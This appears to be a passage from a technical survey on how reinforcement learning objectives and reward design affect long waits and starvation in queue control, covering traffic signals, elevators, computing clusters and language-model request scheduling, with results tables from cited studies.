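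Their paper is a position paper with no experiments. How much the objection matters depends on what the agent can represent. If a controller can serve from any age, it can follow the best discounted rule for γ = 0.9, which serves from age 12, and the conflict between starting states disappears. A network that must handle thousands of combinations of ages is more likely to face such conflicts.

### A single long delay

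In the example with a flat charge and a single side-road car, the average reward is higher if the agent serves the car than if it never does. But the average doesn't depend on when the car leaves:

| Steps before the agent serves the car | Average reward | Total shortfall from 50 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10 | 50 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,051 |
| Never | 49 | No limit |

Relative values distinguish these cases because each further step of waiting earns 49 instead of 50 and leaves the same car waiting, which lowers the relative value by 1. An agent with accurate relative values therefore serves the car at once. A change of 1 in a relative value of −51 is much easier to learn than a 0.01% difference in a discounted return.

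A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest average reward and, among policies with that average, the highest bias from every state. The bias is the relative value without the freedom to set one state's value to zero. Schneckenreither gives an example with two reward sequences, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1, but the first has a bias of 0.5 and the second −0.5, because the second's rewards come later.

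Blackwell optimality also distinguishes between policies with the same average and the same bias. For example, a penalty of 10 now and a penalty of 1 in each of the next ten steps have the same undiscounted total. With γ just below 1, the second has a slightly smaller discounted total, so a Blackwell-optimal policy chooses it.

Bias and Blackwell optimality resolve the objection about a single delay only when policies tie on average reward. Suppose that leaving one car waiting for a million steps permanently raised the average by 0.0001 per step. The policy with the delay would have the higher gain, so bias would not affect the comparison. At one step every five seconds, the improvement would take about 1,600 years to offset the waiting penalty.

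Rare delays that recur do lower the average, but only slightly. If one car in a million waits 1,000 steps and the agent serves all the others at age 9, the average under the growing charge falls from 40.50 to 40.45. Serving every car at age 10 would lower it by about the same amount.

### Starvation that average reward leaves in place

If the side road always holds one car, the flat charge is the same under every policy, so the average reward is highest, at 49, when the side road never gets a green light. Raising the flat charge doesn't change which policy is best.

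Average reward does prevent this neglect in an open queue, where unserved cars accumulate. Suppose a car arrives on the side road every 20 steps and each green lets one car through. If the agent never serves the side road, about T/20 cars are waiting after T steps, and the waiting penalty has averaged about T/40 per step. After 2,000 steps, the total penalty equals the total reward from the busy road. To keep the average reward from falling without limit, the agent must give the side road 5% of the greens. A discounting agent with γ = 0.9 would never serve the side road, however long the queue, because each green there gives up 50 in reward and avoids at most 9 in discounted penalties.

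The protection applies to the class as a whole, not to each job in it. If all jobs take equally long on average, oldest first and newest first still have the same average reward under a flat charge. But for a single server with random (Poisson) arrivals, the mean squared wait is 1/(1 − load) times as large under newest first as under oldest first, or ten times as large at a load of 0.9, by a standard result of queueing theory.

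The protection also disappears if people give up waiting. Suppose one car arrives on the side road every 20 steps and drivers turn back after 30 steps. If the agent never serves them, an average of 1.5 cars are waiting and the average reward is 50 − 1.5 = 48.5. Serving each car at once gives about 47.5. The agent therefore gets more reward by letting every driver leave without a green light, unless the designer also penalises departures without service.

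The ages stay hidden under average reward, so with the growing charge an age-blind agent can still earn at most 36.9 per step. R-learning wouldn't find the random rule that achieves this. Like Q-learning, it gives the next observation the same value after either action, so the agent learns to serve the busy road for ever while its estimate of ρ keeps falling.

The designer must also penalise the waiting itself, because the change in the waiting time of the cars still present averages zero under every stable policy.

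### Conditions for a meaningful average

Most of the theory assumes that a policy has the same average reward from every starting state. The usual condition for this, as Uribe Muriel and colleagues explain, is that the problem is unichain, which means that every policy has exactly one recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process keeps revisiting and never leaves. Checking whether a problem is unichain is NP-hard in general, even when the transition probabilities are known, but it is much easier if some state recurs under every policy.

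The condition can fail at the two-road junction. A policy could serve the car at age 9 but keep the busy road on green at every higher age. Starting from age 0, this policy earns 40.5 per step, as much as the best policy. But if roadworks or a detector fault holds the car until age 10, the car never gets a green. This flaw doesn't affect the average reward in normal operation because ages above 9 don't occur. An agent trained with little exploration could learn such a policy.

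A maximum red time solves this problem. For example, if the signal must serve the side road by age 60, the age returns to 0 under every policy. In many queueing models, the empty queue plays the same role as age 0. Comte and Moyal (2025) assume that their system can always return to it in *Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems*.

The queues also have to be stable. If arrivals exceed capacity, the average cost grows without limit under every policy, so it no longer distinguishes a controller that shares the delay from one that starves a road.

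Even in a stable system, a penalty that grows quickly with waiting time can have an infinite average. Under the best random rule for an age-blind agent, a waiting car waits another step with probability of about 0.86. If the penalty grows by 20% with each step, each age's expected contribution is about 1.2 × 0.86 ≈ 1.03 times that of the age before, so the sum is infinite. With the same penalty, a rule that serves every car by age 9 has a finite average.

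Dimitrakopoulos and Burnetas (2018), in *The Value of Service Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue*, study such unbounded costs in a single queue where the manager decides which customers to admit and how fast to serve them. The holding cost rises with the number of customers present, but they require that it not rise too quickly, so that the discounted cost converges. Under conditions on the cost functions, the best discounted policy then approaches the best average-reward policy as the discount rate approaches zero. Their costs depend on how many customers are present, not on how long each has waited, so the result doesn't directly cover a charge on waiting times.

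Finally, the average should be per unit of time if decisions take different amounts of time. Uribe Muriel and colleagues use

ρ = expected total reward / expected total time.

Suppose a signal always has three cars waiting. The waiting penalty per decision is 15 if the signal makes a decision every 5 seconds, and 30 if it makes one every 10 seconds. The cars wait equally long in both cases, but an agent that maximises average reward per decision would choose the shorter interval.

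### Queueing experiments

Schneckenreither tested an algorithm that subtracts the average reward ρ from every reward and learns two sets of values, one with a discount factor γ close to or equal to 1 and one with a lower γ. The agent considers the actions whose values in the first set are within a tolerance of the best, and uses the second set to choose among them.

He ran it on the simulated queue where Q-learning had rejected too many jobs. Jobs arrived at a rate of 5 and the server finished them at the same rate. Accepting a job earned 12, and at most 20 jobs could wait. Each agent learned for a million steps, and he then measured its performance over 100,000 steps. He repeated this 40 times:

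| Method | Average reward | Mean queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted algorithm, higher γ = 1 | 29.88 | 1.08 |
| Adjusted algorithm, higher γ = 0.999 | 29.77 | 1.12 |
| Adjusted algorithm, higher γ = 0.99 | 26.83 | 1.55 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Highest possible | 30 | 0.67 or 1.12 |

The version with a higher γ of 0.99 did not find the best policy in 12 of the 40 runs, so subtracting the average reward did not remove all sensitivity to γ.

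A test on a five-by-five grid suggests why ordinary Q-learning did so badly. All values start at zero and must rise towards ρ/(1 − γ), about 520 in that test. The states the agent visits most rise first, so they look better and attract more visits. After a million steps, Q-learning valued one corner of the grid at almost 400 and the goal at about 100.

The last row of the table has two queue lengths because two policies tie for the highest average reward. One admits jobs until there are two in the queue, and the other until there are three. Only the second is bias-optimal, because it collects the reward for an extra job sooner. Using bias to break the tie therefore leads to more waiting, since the second policy's mean queue is two-thirds longer.

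The tolerance can also delay service. Schneckenreither set it to 5 in this experiment and set the lower discount factor to 0.8. With the same settings at the two-road junction, the two greens would count as equally good up to age 13, and the lower discount factor would break the tie in favour of the busy road. The side-road car would therefore get its green at age 14 instead of 9.

Raeis and colleagues used R-learning to control delay directly. Jobs pass through three service stations in sequence, and the agent accepts or rejects each one based only on the queue lengths. At most 10% of accepted jobs may take longer than 15 units of time. The rewards for the four possible outcomes are:

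| Decision | Job meets the limit | Job exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| Reject | −1 | 0 |

The rewards for on-time and late jobs cancel out when exactly 10% of accepted jobs are late. The researchers found the right scale for these two rewards by training agents at different scales. Average reward suits a goal about the proportion of late jobs because that proportion is itself a long-run average.

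The delay of an accepted job is unknown until it departs, so the algorithm stores the decision and completes the update then. It credits the reward to that decision, and the agent therefore can't reduce the penalty by postponing a departure. For rejected jobs, a simulation estimates whether they would have stayed within the limit.

Over four training runs, the proportion of late jobs settled at the 10% target, and the agent accepted about 82% of arrivals. The agent also reached the 10% target in a second network with two parallel branches and a limit of 20. Raeis and colleagues did not test a discounted agent, so the results show that average reward can work here, but not that it was necessary. The penalty is also the same whether a job exceeds the limit by 1 or by 100. This could encourage neglect of jobs that are already late, but the stations prevent it by serving jobs in order of arrival.

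The access-control task in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Naik, Wan and colleagues used to test reward centering, has no waiting cost. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on their priority, to use one of ten servers, and the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front of the queue. A rejected customer leaves and earns the agent nothing. Good results on this task show that an algorithm can estimate long-run values, but not how it would treat someone who has waited a long time.

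Comte and Moyal compared three average-reward methods on a system with three customer classes and three servers. Their own method, SAGE, uses a known formula for the long-run distribution of the queue to estimate how a change in the policy affects the average reward. The other two were an average-reward form of Q-learning and actor-critic, which learns a policy and state values together. In the harder of two scenarios, the classes had these properties:

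| Class | Reward for a completed service | Average patience | Compatible servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 3 |

Each method ran ten times for ten million steps. Q-learning improved fastest for about the first 10,000 steps, but SAGE and actor-critic later overtook it. The most flexible version of SAGE ended with the highest average reward. It admitted nearly all customers in classes 1 and 3 and rejected some in class 2, which competes with class 3 for the third server. When classes 1 and 3 swapped patience levels, Q-learning never took the lead.

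These queues are stable under any policy because customers can give up and leave, which also limits how much reward an agent can lose by neglecting a class. The three classes arrive equally often, so an agent that ignored class 1 entirely would lose at most 1/19, or about 5%, of the reward available if everyone completed service. The system does not penalise waiting itself, and Comte and Moyal did not compare average reward with discounting.

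### Setting an end date

A finite-horizon objective adds up the undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. It suits a system that stops, such as a service desk that closes at night. Unlike the average over an endless run, the sum counts every step of a single delay in full.

The agent's best action now depends on how much time is left. With a flat charge and one side-road car, serving adds 50 to the total charge and saves 1 in each later step, so it is worthwhile only if more than 50 steps remain afterwards. With the growing charge, serving a car of age 9 lowers the age by 10 in every later step until the next side-road green. If fewer than five steps remain afterwards, this saves less than 50, so the car doesn't get a green before the end. The state must therefore include the time remaining, and the designer needs an extra penalty for anyone still waiting at the end if they will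 suffer from the delay.

This table compares the three objectives for an agent that sees ages:

| | Discounted | Average reward | Finite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, flat charge | Serves at once if γ is above 50/51, otherwise never | Must serve eventually; bias selects at once | Serves at once if more than 50 later steps remain, otherwise never |
| A car always waiting, flat charge | Never serves | Never serves | Never serves |
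| A car always waiting, growing charge | Serves at age 12 for γ = 0.9 and age 9 for γ = 0.99 | Serves at age 9 | Serves at about age 9 until near the end |
| Cost of 1,000 steps of waiting, flat charge | About 100 for γ = 0.99 | None if it happens only once | 1,000 |
| Extra information in the state | None | None | Time remaining |
| Main practical difficulty | Choosing γ and learning when it is near 1 | Ensuring stable queues and one average from every start | Neglect just before the end |

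## Results from elevators, traffic lights and request schedulers

Researchers have trained agents with waiting penalties on simulated elevators, traffic lights and computing clusters. To explain a long wait in one of these experiments, we need to know whether the researchers varied the shape of the penalty, the waiting times included in the state, the discounting or the use of average reward. Most studies vary only one of these, and many report only average waits.

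### Elevators in 1995

Crites and Barto (1995), in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to run four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building during the afternoon rush to the lobby. Each car had its own agent, whose only real choice was whether to stop at the next floor or pass it. All the agents received the same penalty, the sum of the squared waiting times of everyone waiting for a car at that moment.

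The neural network that made the decisions had 47 inputs. Eighteen described the "down" buttons on the nine upper floors, with two inputs per button. One gave the time since someone pressed the button, which is the head-of-line wait on that floor, and the other was on if nobody had pressed it. Sixteen inputs gave the car's position and direction, and ten gave the positions of the other cars. Two showed whether the car was at the highest floor with a waiting passenger and whether it was at the floor with the longest wait. The last input was a constant.

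Elevator decisions come at irregular intervals, so Crites and Barto discounted by time instead of by step. With their rate of 0.01 per second, a penalty t seconds later has weight e^(−0.01t), which is 0.86 after 15 seconds, 0.55 after a minute and 0.37 after 100 seconds. They used this rate in all their experiments, so the results don't show how discounting affects long waits.

A passenger who had already waited d seconds added d² per second to the penalty, so a total wait of w seconds added about w³/3 before discounting. A 60-second wait was therefore penalised 64 times as heavily as a 15-second wait, whereas squaring the total wait would have made it 16 times. Discounting reduced the ratio from 64 to about 46.

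The agents trained for 60,000 hours of simulated time. The table compares them with several conventional controllers over 30 further hours:

| Controller | Mean wait (seconds) | Mean squared wait | Waits above 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car serves its own sector | 21.4 | 674 | 1.12% |
| Longest-waiting floor first | 19.1 | 534 | 0.89% |
| Highest waiting floor first | 16.8 | 396 | 0.16% |
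| Search for the lowest squared waits | 16.0 | 359 | 0.11% |
| Search for the fastest way to empty the building | 15.1 | 338 | 0.25% |
| Learning agents, one shared network | 14.8 | 320 | 0.09% |
| Learning agents, separate networks | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |

The learning agents had the lowest value on every measure. The rule that sends cars to the longest-waiting floor did much worse even though it uses waiting times directly, probably because it ignores travel distance and the passengers a car could pick up on the way.

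The agents' advantage on long waits did not always last when the traffic changed. Crites and Barto added two upward passengers per minute at the lobby without retraining the agents. The agents with separate networks still had a slightly lower mean squared wait than the search for the lowest squared waits (468 against 476), but 1.40% of their passengers waited more than a minute, compared with 0.50% under the search. With four upward passengers per minute, the agents did better than the search on both measures.

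### Penalties from true and estimated waits

The simulator records when each passenger arrives, but a real elevator system records only when someone presses the button. Crites and Barto therefore calculated the penalty in two ways. One used the true waits of all passengers, which the agents never observed. The other used the time since the button press as the first passenger's wait and estimated the waits of the rest.

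If passengers arrive at random at a rate λ and someone pressed the button d seconds ago, the expected penalty per second for that floor is

d² + λ ∫₀ᵈ x² dx = d² + λd³/3.

Li and colleagues use the same calculation to replace a list of ages with the oldest age. If a button was pressed 30 seconds ago and λ = 0.02, the first passenger contributes 900 and the others contribute an expected total of 180.

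The system estimated λ as the reciprocal of the time between the last pick-up at a floor and the next press of its button, so a gap of 50 seconds gave a rate of 0.02 per second. An estimate from a single gap is crude, and a very short gap would produce an enormous penalty, so Crites and Barto capped the rate at 0.04 per second, below the true rate of 0.06 in the busiest five minutes.

In 1995 they reported that the estimated penalties produced somewhat better results than the true ones, presumably because the algorithm was learning average values anyway. An agent that sees only how long ago a floor's button was pressed can't tell whether two or ten people are waiting there. The resulting differences in the true penalty look like noise to the agent, and the estimate removes much of it.

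Crites and Barto's longer article, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (1998), reports the opposite result, with a mean squared wait of 332 using true waits and 342 using estimates. With true waits, 0.07% of passengers waited more than a minute (roughly 16 of some 23,000), compared with 0.16% (roughly 36) with estimates. Both differences are small, and the article's margins of error cover variation in the test traffic but not between training runs.

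The two penalties were probably too similar for the difference to matter much. After 15 seconds, even the highest permitted arrival rate adds only a fifth to the first passenger's contribution. The comparison changed the information used to calculate the penalty but not the agents' inputs.

### Hiding the elapsed times

The 1998 article also includes a test in which the state varied while the penalty and the discount rate stayed the same. Crites and Barto trained agents with four descriptions of the buttons and three descriptions of the other cars. The table shows the mean squared wait for each combination:

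| Information about buttons | Positions of other cars | Numbers of other cars above and below | Nothing about other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for each button | 370 | 428 | 474 |
| Each button on or off | 471 | 409 | 553 |
| Numbers of calls above and below | 449 | 390 | 530 |
| Nothing | 1,161 | 778 | 827 |

The first two rows differ in whether the agents saw the elapsed times. When they did, the mean squared wait was 21% lower if they also saw the positions of the other cars and 14% lower if they saw nothing about the other cars, but 5% higher if they saw only the numbers of other cars above and below.

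Each figure comes from one training run, and Crites and Barto warn that the results are noisy. The elapsed times probably helped in the first column, where the gap is about 100, but the table doesn't show a consistent benefit. It also omits the share of long waits, and hiding the elapsed times could have left a few passengers waiting much longer without much effect on the mean.

Training time had a larger effect. With the same penalty, discount rate and inputs, agents that trained for 950 hours left 1.69% of passengers waiting more than a minute, compared with 0.07% after 60,000 hours. Too little training can therefore be enough to cause many long waits.

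### A steeper penalty at a traffic light

Raeis and Leon-Garcia varied the shape of the penalty but not the state, which includes the summed waits on each approach. They compared α = 0, which leaves only the flat penalty, with α = 2, where α is the weight on squared waits. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision.

The junction, simulated in SUMO, joined a major road with three lanes in each direction and a minor road with two. Cars on the major road arrived at a steady average rate, while those on the minor road came in bursts. The signal had a minimum green time, but the paper describes no maximum, so the agent could in principle have kept one road on red indefinitely. Training lasted 400 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

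With α = 2, the 95th percentile of waits and the longest wait in each episode were much lower. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact values.

Since both agents received the summed waits, the improvement must come from the change in penalty. With α = 0, the agent had this information but no incentive to use it to prioritise cars that had already waited a long time. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent with α = 2 needed the summed waits, because Raeis and Leon-Garcia did not train an α = 2 agent without them. Changing α also changes the size of the rewards, which can affect how quickly a network learns. A car in its twentieth step of waiting incurs a penalty of 79 with α = 2 and 1 with α = 0.

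They then compared the agent with α = 2 with two conventional controllers. Max-pressure gives a green light to the road whose incoming queues most exceed its outgoing queues, and a self-organising controller switches when enough cars are waiting at the red. On the major road, the agent had the shortest maximum wait. On the minor road, the agent and max-pressure did best, and the self-organising controller left more cars waiting for a very long time. Max-pressure uses only queue lengths, so at least on the minor road, a rule that ignored how long cars had waited could match an agent that used this information.

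### Eleven rewards on the same roads

*Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Koohy, Stein and colleagues, University of Southampton, 2022) compared eleven reward functions on a simulated road network from Ingolstadt, Germany. A separate agent controlled each junction. All agents saw the number of vehicles in each lane, their speeds, the queue length and the total waiting time at the junction. The researchers trained agents 20 times with each reward and compared them with MOVA, a commercial controller common in Britain.

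The table shows mean waits in seconds for normal traffic and for a test in which each car had a 50% chance of being duplicated:

| Reward based on | Normal traffic | Heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait times queue length | 40.9 | 117.6 |
| Summed waits divided by the longest wait | 28.8 | 174.4 |
| Longest wait | 45.4 | 182.4 |
| Summed waits | 33.6 | 185.5 |
| No learning (MOVA) | 163.0 | 219.6 |
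| Queue length | 66.6 | 320.4 |
| Squared queue length | 63.2 | 328.8 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 652.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,380.3 |

The queue-length reward did worse than the four rewards above MOVA in the table, even though its flat penalty is the one that adds up to total waiting time. Penalties that grow with waiting time don't match the mean wait more closely, so they must have helped the agents learn or coordinate. Koohy and colleagues suggest that an agent with a queue-length reward nearly always favours the busiest direction and leaves some crossing cars waiting a long time. An agent that is also penalised for the longest wait is less likely to do this.

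The ranking among the best rewards is uncertain. In heavier traffic, multiplying the longest wait by the queue length gave a much lower mean than dividing the summed waits by the longest wait. But the medians over the 20 runs were almost identical, at 90.5 and 90.9 seconds, so a minority of bad runs produced most of the difference.

These averages may also hide starvation. The simulator excludes unfinished journeys, so a car still stuck at a red light when the simulation ends doesn't raise the mean wait. Koohy and colleagues warn that this can make a poor controller look better than one that gets more cars through. They limited the increase in traffic partly for this reason.

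The reward that produced the lowest mean wait in normal traffic could even encourage starvation. It divides the summed waits by a maximum waiting time. If that maximum is the longest wait among the cars present, ten cars that have each waited 10 seconds give a penalty of 10. If one of them has instead waited 300 seconds, the penalty falls to 1.3, because the sum is divided by 300 rather than 10. The study doesn't report the longest waits, so its results can't show whether starvation occurred.

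### Steeper penalties without waits in the state

The DeCoR controller for a university street starts from the same product of longest wait and queue length, but its agent sees no waiting times. In addition to the exponential version of the penalty, Poudel and colleagues tested a version that increases linearly. Both reduced waits relative to the basic penalty on the same street layout:

| Reduction | Linear version | Exponential version |
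|---|---|---|
| Total wait, vehicles | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Total wait, pedestrians | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Longest wait, vehicles | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Longest wait, pedestrians | 1.0% | 17.8% |

Total waits fell along with extreme waits, although shortening extreme waits might be expected to increase waiting overall. The agent with the basic penalty had evidently not found a good policy, and the steeper penalties seem to have given the agent a clearer learning signal. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the penalty's effect on the agent's goal from its effect on learning.

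In *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021) trained agents that observed only the queue lengths and the current phase. The reward was minus the summed queue lengths, so neither the state nor the reward included waiting times. Each green lasted at least six seconds, and an agent could then extend it by three seconds any number of times. At a simple crossroads, the best agent caused about 21,300 seconds of delay in an hour, compared with 27,200 for MOVA. At a junction with three lanes on each approach, the figures were about 135,200 and 260,300.

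These agents trained with 400 vehicles per hour on each incoming lane of the crossroads and each approach of the larger junction. No road was quiet enough for a car to wait alone for long, so queue length was a fairly good substitute for how long cars had waited. The study reports total delay and queue lengths but not individual waiting times.

### Fixed limits and corridors

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* uses a fixed rule to limit how long a red light can last, whatever the agent learns. The signal goes through its phases in a set order, and no green lasts more than 60 seconds. With four phases, for example, a red could last at most three minutes plus the time for changing the lights. The reward also has a waiting term with a weight of 0.3, but the controller limits the total reward to between −100 and 100. Once congestion pushes the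 reward to −100, further waiting adds nothing to the penalty, and only the set order and the 60-second limit still prevent a longer red.

On a road with several signals, the designer must decide which waits count. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates seven junctions on a main road in Atlanta, and each agent's penalty counts only the delay at its own junction. Counting earlier delays too would put side streets at a disadvantage. For example, a car on the main road that had waited 60 seconds at earlier signals and 5 seconds at this one would look more urgent than a side-street car that had waited 40 seconds, even though the side-street car had waited longer at this junction.

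The change in accumulated waiting also remains in use as a reward. In *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026), the basic reward is the fall in the summed waits of vehicles currently approaching the junctions, so a car's departure raises the reward by that car's entire wait. The proposed final design adds terms for fairness and for coordination between junctions.

### Average reward at traffic lights

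Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Average Cost for Adaptive Control of Traffic Lights*, say they were the first to train traffic-light agents on a long-run average cost. The cost at each step was a weighted sum of the queue lengths and the times since each lane's signal turned red, with higher weights for main roads. They included the red times for fairness, and these times grew even when no car was waiting.

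The agents could record exact queue lengths and red times only in a network of two junctions. In larger networks, they saw whether each queue was short, medium or long and whether each red light had lasted longer than a threshold. This is the capped-age problem, because the cost kept growing after the threshold while the agent's information stayed the same.

Prashanth and Bhatnagar tested a form of Q-learning and an actor-critic method with this limited information. The actor-critic method, which learned probabilities for its actions, did better overall. The researchers attribute the difference to instability in Q-learning, whose parameters kept oscillating, although random choice can help when an agent can't distinguish a long red light from a very long one.

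The study compared average-cost agents with fixed signal timings, and reports average waits and the number of road users who completed their journeys. It didn't include a discounted version of the same agents, so it doesn't show how much the average-cost objective contributed.

*Learning-based traffic signal control algorithms with neighborhood information sharing*, by Aziz, Zhu and Ukkusuri, applies R-learning to a network of 18 junctions where neighbouring signals share information. They report significantly better system performance than with fixed signals, adaptive signals and other reinforcement learning schemes. A few drivers could still have very long waits even if the system as a whole improves.

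### Schedulers for computing clusters

Reinforcement learning schedulers for shared computers are often trained to optimise averages. The agent in *Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO) for High Performance Computing Scheduling* (2025) can minimise average waiting time, turnaround time or slowdown, or maximise the use of the machines. A neural network scores each waiting job and turns the scores into each job's probability of being chosen next.

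Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the running time. A one-hour wait gives a one-minute job a slowdown of 61 but a ten-hour job a slowdown of 1.1. Minimising average slowdown therefore strongly favours letting long jobs wait. The bounded version used in this study sets a minimum running time in the calculation, which keeps very short jobs from dominating the average but doesn't remove the preference for short jobs.

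The survey *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Long jobs waited longer and short jobs waited less under one reinforcement learning scheduler than under DeepRM, an earlier learning scheduler. Short jobs were more likely to fit into gaps left by other jobs.

*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) describes an agent that sets priorities for deep-learning jobs. The designers select eight input features from a set of candidates that includes each job's submission time and an urgency score. The network can calculate a job's age from its submission time only if it also has the current time.

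Some studies do report the longest wait. *Improving the Efficiency of a Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Power Management System* (2025) describes an agent that switches computers on and off to save energy. The best agent, which trained on a planned sequence of tasks, had a shorter maximum wait than both an agent trained without such a sequence and a rule that switches machines off after 15 idle minutes. This suggests that the order of training tasks can affect extreme waits, as training time did with the elevators.

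### Requests to language models

A language-model service must schedule requests before the answer lengths are known. Processing the requests with the shortest expected answers first reduces average delay, but under heavy load new short requests can keep being processed before a long one.

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a range of possible answer lengths from the text of each request. The scheduler turns this prediction into a score that rises with the expected length and the risk of a very long answer, and serves the lowest score first. Waiting time is not an input to the network. Instead, a fixed rule multiplies the score by

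0.9^(t/30),

where t is the number of seconds the request has waited.

The scores of two waiting requests shrink by the same factor every second, so the rule doesn't change their order once both are in the queue, provided their original scores stay fixed. It protects an old request only against later arrivals. If a long request's original score is ten times that of a short one, the short request can overtake it only by arriving within about 11 minutes after it, because 0.9^(t/30) falls to 0.1 after 656 seconds. If the long request's original score is only twice as high, the limit is about 3.3 minutes.

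The service limits the length of each answer, and therefore the scores. After a certain time, no new arrival can overtake a waiting request, so the rule prevents starvation as long as the service can keep up with demand. The scheduler reduced delay per token (a short piece of text) by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best alternative. That result is for the whole scheduler, including its predictions, and doesn't show how much the waiting rule reduced the longest waits.

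*Beyond Prediction* (2026) tests for starvation directly. Its scheduler, UniBoost, served requests to a language model on eight processors at about 99% of capacity. The researchers checked whether long requests took longer to complete when they arrived later in the test, and found an increase of only about 0.0003 seconds per request, or three seconds over 10,000 requests. They conclude that none of the schedulers they compared caused starvation below full capacity.

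The test detects delays that keep growing, but a scheduler could pass it and still make an occasional request wait an extremely long time. The researchers also measured the 99th percentile of the time that long requests spent interrupted by other requests. UniBoost was comparable on this measure, and on total completion time for long requests, to schedulers that knew the answer lengths in advance.

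### Comparisons that are still missing

The table lists the learning experiments that come closest to separating the causes of long waits:

| Study | Varied | Kept the same | Measure of long waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crites and Barto, 1998 | Elapsed times shown or hidden | Penalty and discounting | Mean squared wait |
| Raeis and Leon-Garcia | Shape of penalty | State with summed waits, discounting | 95th percentile and longest wait |
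| Koohy and colleagues | Reward function | State with total waiting time | None |
| Poudel and colleagues | Shape of penalty | State without waits | Longest wait |
| Prashanth and Bhatnagar | Learning method and detail of the state | Average cost | None |

None of these experiments varies the state and the objective separately while also reporting the longest waits. The elevator test compares including ages in the state with leaving them out, but only under one steep penalty. The traffic tests change the penalty but keep the state the same. We therefore can't tell whether including ages helps more under a growing penalty than under a flat one, as the theory predicts.

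A direct test would train the same kind of agent on the same traffic with waiting times visible or hidden, a flat or growing penalty, and a discounted or average-reward objective. Each of the eight combinations would need several training runs. The traffic should include a quiet side road with no maximum red time protecting it, and the results should count cars still waiting when the simulation ends.
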